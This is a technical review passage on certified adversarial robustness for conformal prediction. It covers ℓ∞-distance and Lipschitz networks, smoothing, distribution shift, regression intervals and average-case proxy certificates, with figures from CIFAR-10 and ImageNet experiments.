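These networks are hard to train because only the coordinate with the largest difference affects a neuron's output, so for each image the gradient reaches only one weight per neuron. The original method starts with a smoother ℓp distance and gradually raises p, but this temporarily weakens the Lipschitz bound. For six layers of 5,120 neurons, the bound is about 600 at p = 8 and falls to about 1.05 at p = 1,000.

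Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* that only 1.62% of CIFAR-10 training images reached the target margin under the original hinge loss. They replaced it with a mixture that relies on cross-entropy while p is small and shifts to a clipped hinge loss as p grows. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 rose from 33.30% to 40.06%. They also proved that a two-layer network with one hidden neuron per training image could certify the whole training set at a radius of about 0.106, more than three times 8/255. The remaining difficulty is therefore training the networks and generalizing to new images.

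In 2021, a certified accuracy of 40.06% was at least 5 percentage points higher than that of methods that propagate bounds through conventional networks. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues proposed SortNet, which generalizes the ℓ∞-distance neuron. It works on a variant of ImageNet, where it trained 22 times faster than the best earlier method.

Massena and colleagues suggest ℓ∞-distance networks as future work. If such a network has a clean accuracy near 50% on CIFAR-10, its prediction sets will probably contain several labels even before the correction.

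### Existing and remote models

Lip-rcp accepts any valid Lipschitz constant, but the constant is small enough to be useful only if the network was trained to keep it small. A defender who has a finished conventional model, or who queries one over the internet, usually can't retrain it. Smoothing works in both cases because it needs only the model's outputs on noisy inputs.

Retraining under a Lipschitz constraint also tends to reduce accuracy, which enlarges the sets even without an attack. In one of the CIFAR-10 networks, the top label is correct for 72.6% of images, so a 90% coverage target requires the sets to include the correct label for nearly two thirds of the rest. The defender has to lower the threshold to include those labels, which also admits wrong labels on easy images. Ordinary sets from that network contained about 1.17 wrong labels on average, compared with 0.19 for an unconstrained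 ResNet50.

At small radii, accuracy can affect set size more than the correction does. This network's ordinary sets were larger on average than the robust sets of the 1-Lipschitz VGG at ε = 0.03.

A tight estimate of an existing network's Lipschitz constant would make lip-rcp applicable, but the sets might still be very large. The ResNet-56 described earlier loses its margin so quickly that at least one of its logits must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 73. Even a perfect estimate would therefore give a correction of at least 2.2 at radius 0.03 and 9.1 at radius 0.125. As Brau and colleagues explain, training has to move the decision boundary away from the images, because a better estimate does not change where the boundary is.

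The defender could instead train a Lipschitz network to imitate the existing model's outputs. The coverage guarantee would still hold, because calibration happens after training. Some indirect evidence suggests that imitation helps. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trained ReLU networks to match the output probabilities of an adversarially trained teacher while keeping the bounds on their own outputs tight. Certified accuracy was up to 5.40 percentage points higher than when the networks imitated the teacher's internal features. However, the teacher was already robust and had the same architecture as its student, so imitating an ordinary model may work less well.

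### Changes outside the ball

Many everyday changes to an image have an ℓ2 length far greater than any radius in the lip-rcp tests. On a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, brightening every value by 0.1 has a length of 5.5. Turning one black pixel white has a length of 1.7, and covering a 5 × 5 patch can reach 8.7. Rotation, fog and snow alter most of the pixels. The robust coverage guarantee does not apply to any of these changes, including those an attacker can make with a sticker.

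A Lipschitz constant can still help if a single number describes the change. Suppose an attacker may brighten or darken a whole CIFAR-10 image by up to 0.1, and ignore clipping at black and white. The possible clean images then lie on a line of length 11.1 through the received image. The defender can run the network at 222 evenly spaced points on this line, so that every possible clean image is within 0.025 of one of them. With L = 1, the highest logit that a label reaches at these points, plus 0.025, is a valid upper limit for its clean logit. This takes about as many passes as smoothing, but the correction is 0.025 instead of 5.5. Rotation is harder to handle this way because interpolating between pixels loses information, so the defender cannot exactly undo the rotation.

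For text, edit distance can replace the pixel norm. Brau and colleagues describe a method by Abad Rocamora and co-authors that bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to edit distance. The method then certifies a prediction against a stated number of edits in one forward pass.

The changes available to an attacker do not always form a ball around the input. For example, an attacker who disguises network traffic can greatly change the number and size of the packets it sends, but cannot change what the remote server controls. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* studies this problem for language models that classify traffic, and notes that a Lipschitz bound is difficult to obtain for such models. Its first defence, calibrating on randomly perturbed traffic, restores coverage against attackers who perturb traffic in the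 same random way. However, an attacker who repeatedly queried the model's score for the true label lowered coverage by up to 19 percentage points.

The second defence gives the classifier only features that the attacker cannot influence, either directly or by changing other features from which they are calculated. Attacks then leave coverage exactly unchanged. None of 180 attempted attacks altered these features. However, clean accuracy was 7 to 14 points lower. Removing only the features that the attacker controls directly left a coverage gap of 0.5 to 1 point.

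Distribution shift is a separate problem, because it changes the clean inputs. The same study proves that coverage falls by at most δ, the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration and test scores. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. With a Lipschitz bound, the robust set contains the true label whenever the ordinary set would have contained it on the clean input, so coverage under both shift and attack is at least 1 − α − δ. With a 90% target and δ = 0.05, the guarantee is 85%, and calibrating at 95% restores it to 90%.

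Massena and colleagues also mention a 2025 framework by Aolaritei and co-authors that covers both local and global changes. It uses the Lévy–Prokhorov distance to model shifts in which a share ρ of inputs can change arbitrarily and the rest move by at most ε. With a Lipschitz network, the defender can calibrate at level 1 − α + ρ and lower the logit threshold by L·ε. For α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.03, the calibration level is 93%.

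Both approaches require the defender to assume a value for δ or ρ, because the calibration data cannot show how future inputs will differ. Recalibrating on recent examples avoids this assumption but requires labeling them.

### Regression

Massena and colleagues tested only classifiers and mention regression as a possible extension. Suppose that a network f predicts one number and has a Lipschitz constant L. If the score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, an attack can change it by at most L·ε, and the robust interval is

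f(x′) ± (q + L·ε).

Choosing L is harder in regression than in classification. Logits have no units, so dividing them all by ten doesn't change the predicted class. A regression output is in the units of the quantity it predicts, so it has to change at least as fast as that quantity. Suppose a network estimates age from photographs, and two photographs at a distance of 4 show people whose ages differ by 20 years. A network with L below 5 cannot get both ages right.

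A larger L usually reduces the ordinary error q but increases the correction Lε. If q is 9 years at L = 1, 6 years at L = 5 and 5 years at L = 20, the robust intervals at ε = 0.25 extend 9.25, 7.25 and 10 years on each side of the prediction. The network with the narrowest ordinary intervals, L = 20, has the widest robust ones. The defender therefore has to know the radius before training, and should choose L on data not used for calibration.

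Many regression methods also vary the width of the interval from input to input. A common score divides the absolute error by a second prediction, u(x), of how large the error is likely to be. If u has Lipschitz constant L_u, the robust interval extends

q · (u(x′) + L_u·ε) + L·ε

on each side. The second network therefore needs a certified constant too, and a large q multiplies its effect.

### Average guarantees

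Lip-rcp bounds the effect of an attack on every image, but some researchers doubt that this is worthwhile. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi and colleagues argue that most inputs to a deployed system are clean, so computing a computationally demanding certificate for each one is wasteful. Their proxy certificate, which approves or rejects a prediction after one noisy forward pass, limits false approvals only on average.

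Calibration uses noisy images and a stricter level, Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − ε/σ), to keep false approvals under attack at or below 5%. The last column of the table gives this level for the ImageNet tests with a noise-trained ResNet-50 and σ = 0.5.

| Radius ε | Smoothing: correct and certified | Proxy: correct and approved | Measured false approvals | Calibration level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% | 2.29% | 2.7% |
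| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% | 1.25% | 1.6% |
| 0.50 | 47.6% | 28.0% | 0.26% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | none | none | 0.08% |

The proxy fails at radius 0.75 because the calibration set is too small. Like conformal prediction, the calibration formula counts the new image as a possible error, so the lowest error rate it can establish with 500 calibration images is 1/501, or 0.2%. A level of 0.08% would require about 1,200 images. Another version uses up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image instead. With a vision transformer, it approved 38.9% of predictions at radius 0.75, compared with 59.8% for full smoothing.

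The defender can also send rejected images to the full certificate. At radius 0.14, this raised the approval rate from 56.1% to 72.4%, but it also raised the average number of certification passes from 1 to 779.

The proxy saves no computation compared with a Lipschitz network. At radius 0.14, the largest LipNeXt model certifies 41.2% of ImageNet images correctly with a single pass. The proxy approves 48.5% correctly but needs 51 passes, including 50 to choose the label. It achieves higher certified accuracy and works with any model, but its guarantee is weaker.

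Averaging is easier to justify for prediction sets, because their coverage guarantee is already an average. Lip-rcp protects each individual image, which is more than the definition of robust coverage requires, and RCP1 does not provide this extra protection.

In 2023, Ghosh and co-authors proposed averaging over perturbations instead of images, using a fixed noise distribution. Massena and colleagues do not consider the method certifiable without assumptions about how attackers choose their perturbations.

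An average error rate over all images can hide higher rates in some groups. The proxy's 5% limit applies to all images, including those it rejects, so if it approves 29% of predictions, as it did at radius 0.50, up to 17% of the approvals could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the error rate can also exceed 5% in rare classes.

The difference matters most when attackers choose which images to submit as well as how to alter them. Suppose they submit only images from a class that the sets cover 60% of the time without an attack. Neither lip-rcp nor RCP1 then guarantees 90% coverage. If lip-rcp's ordinary sets cover the class 60% of the time, its robust sets still do so at least as often under any permitted perturbation. With RCP1, coverage could fall from 60% to about 40% at ε/σ = 0.5.
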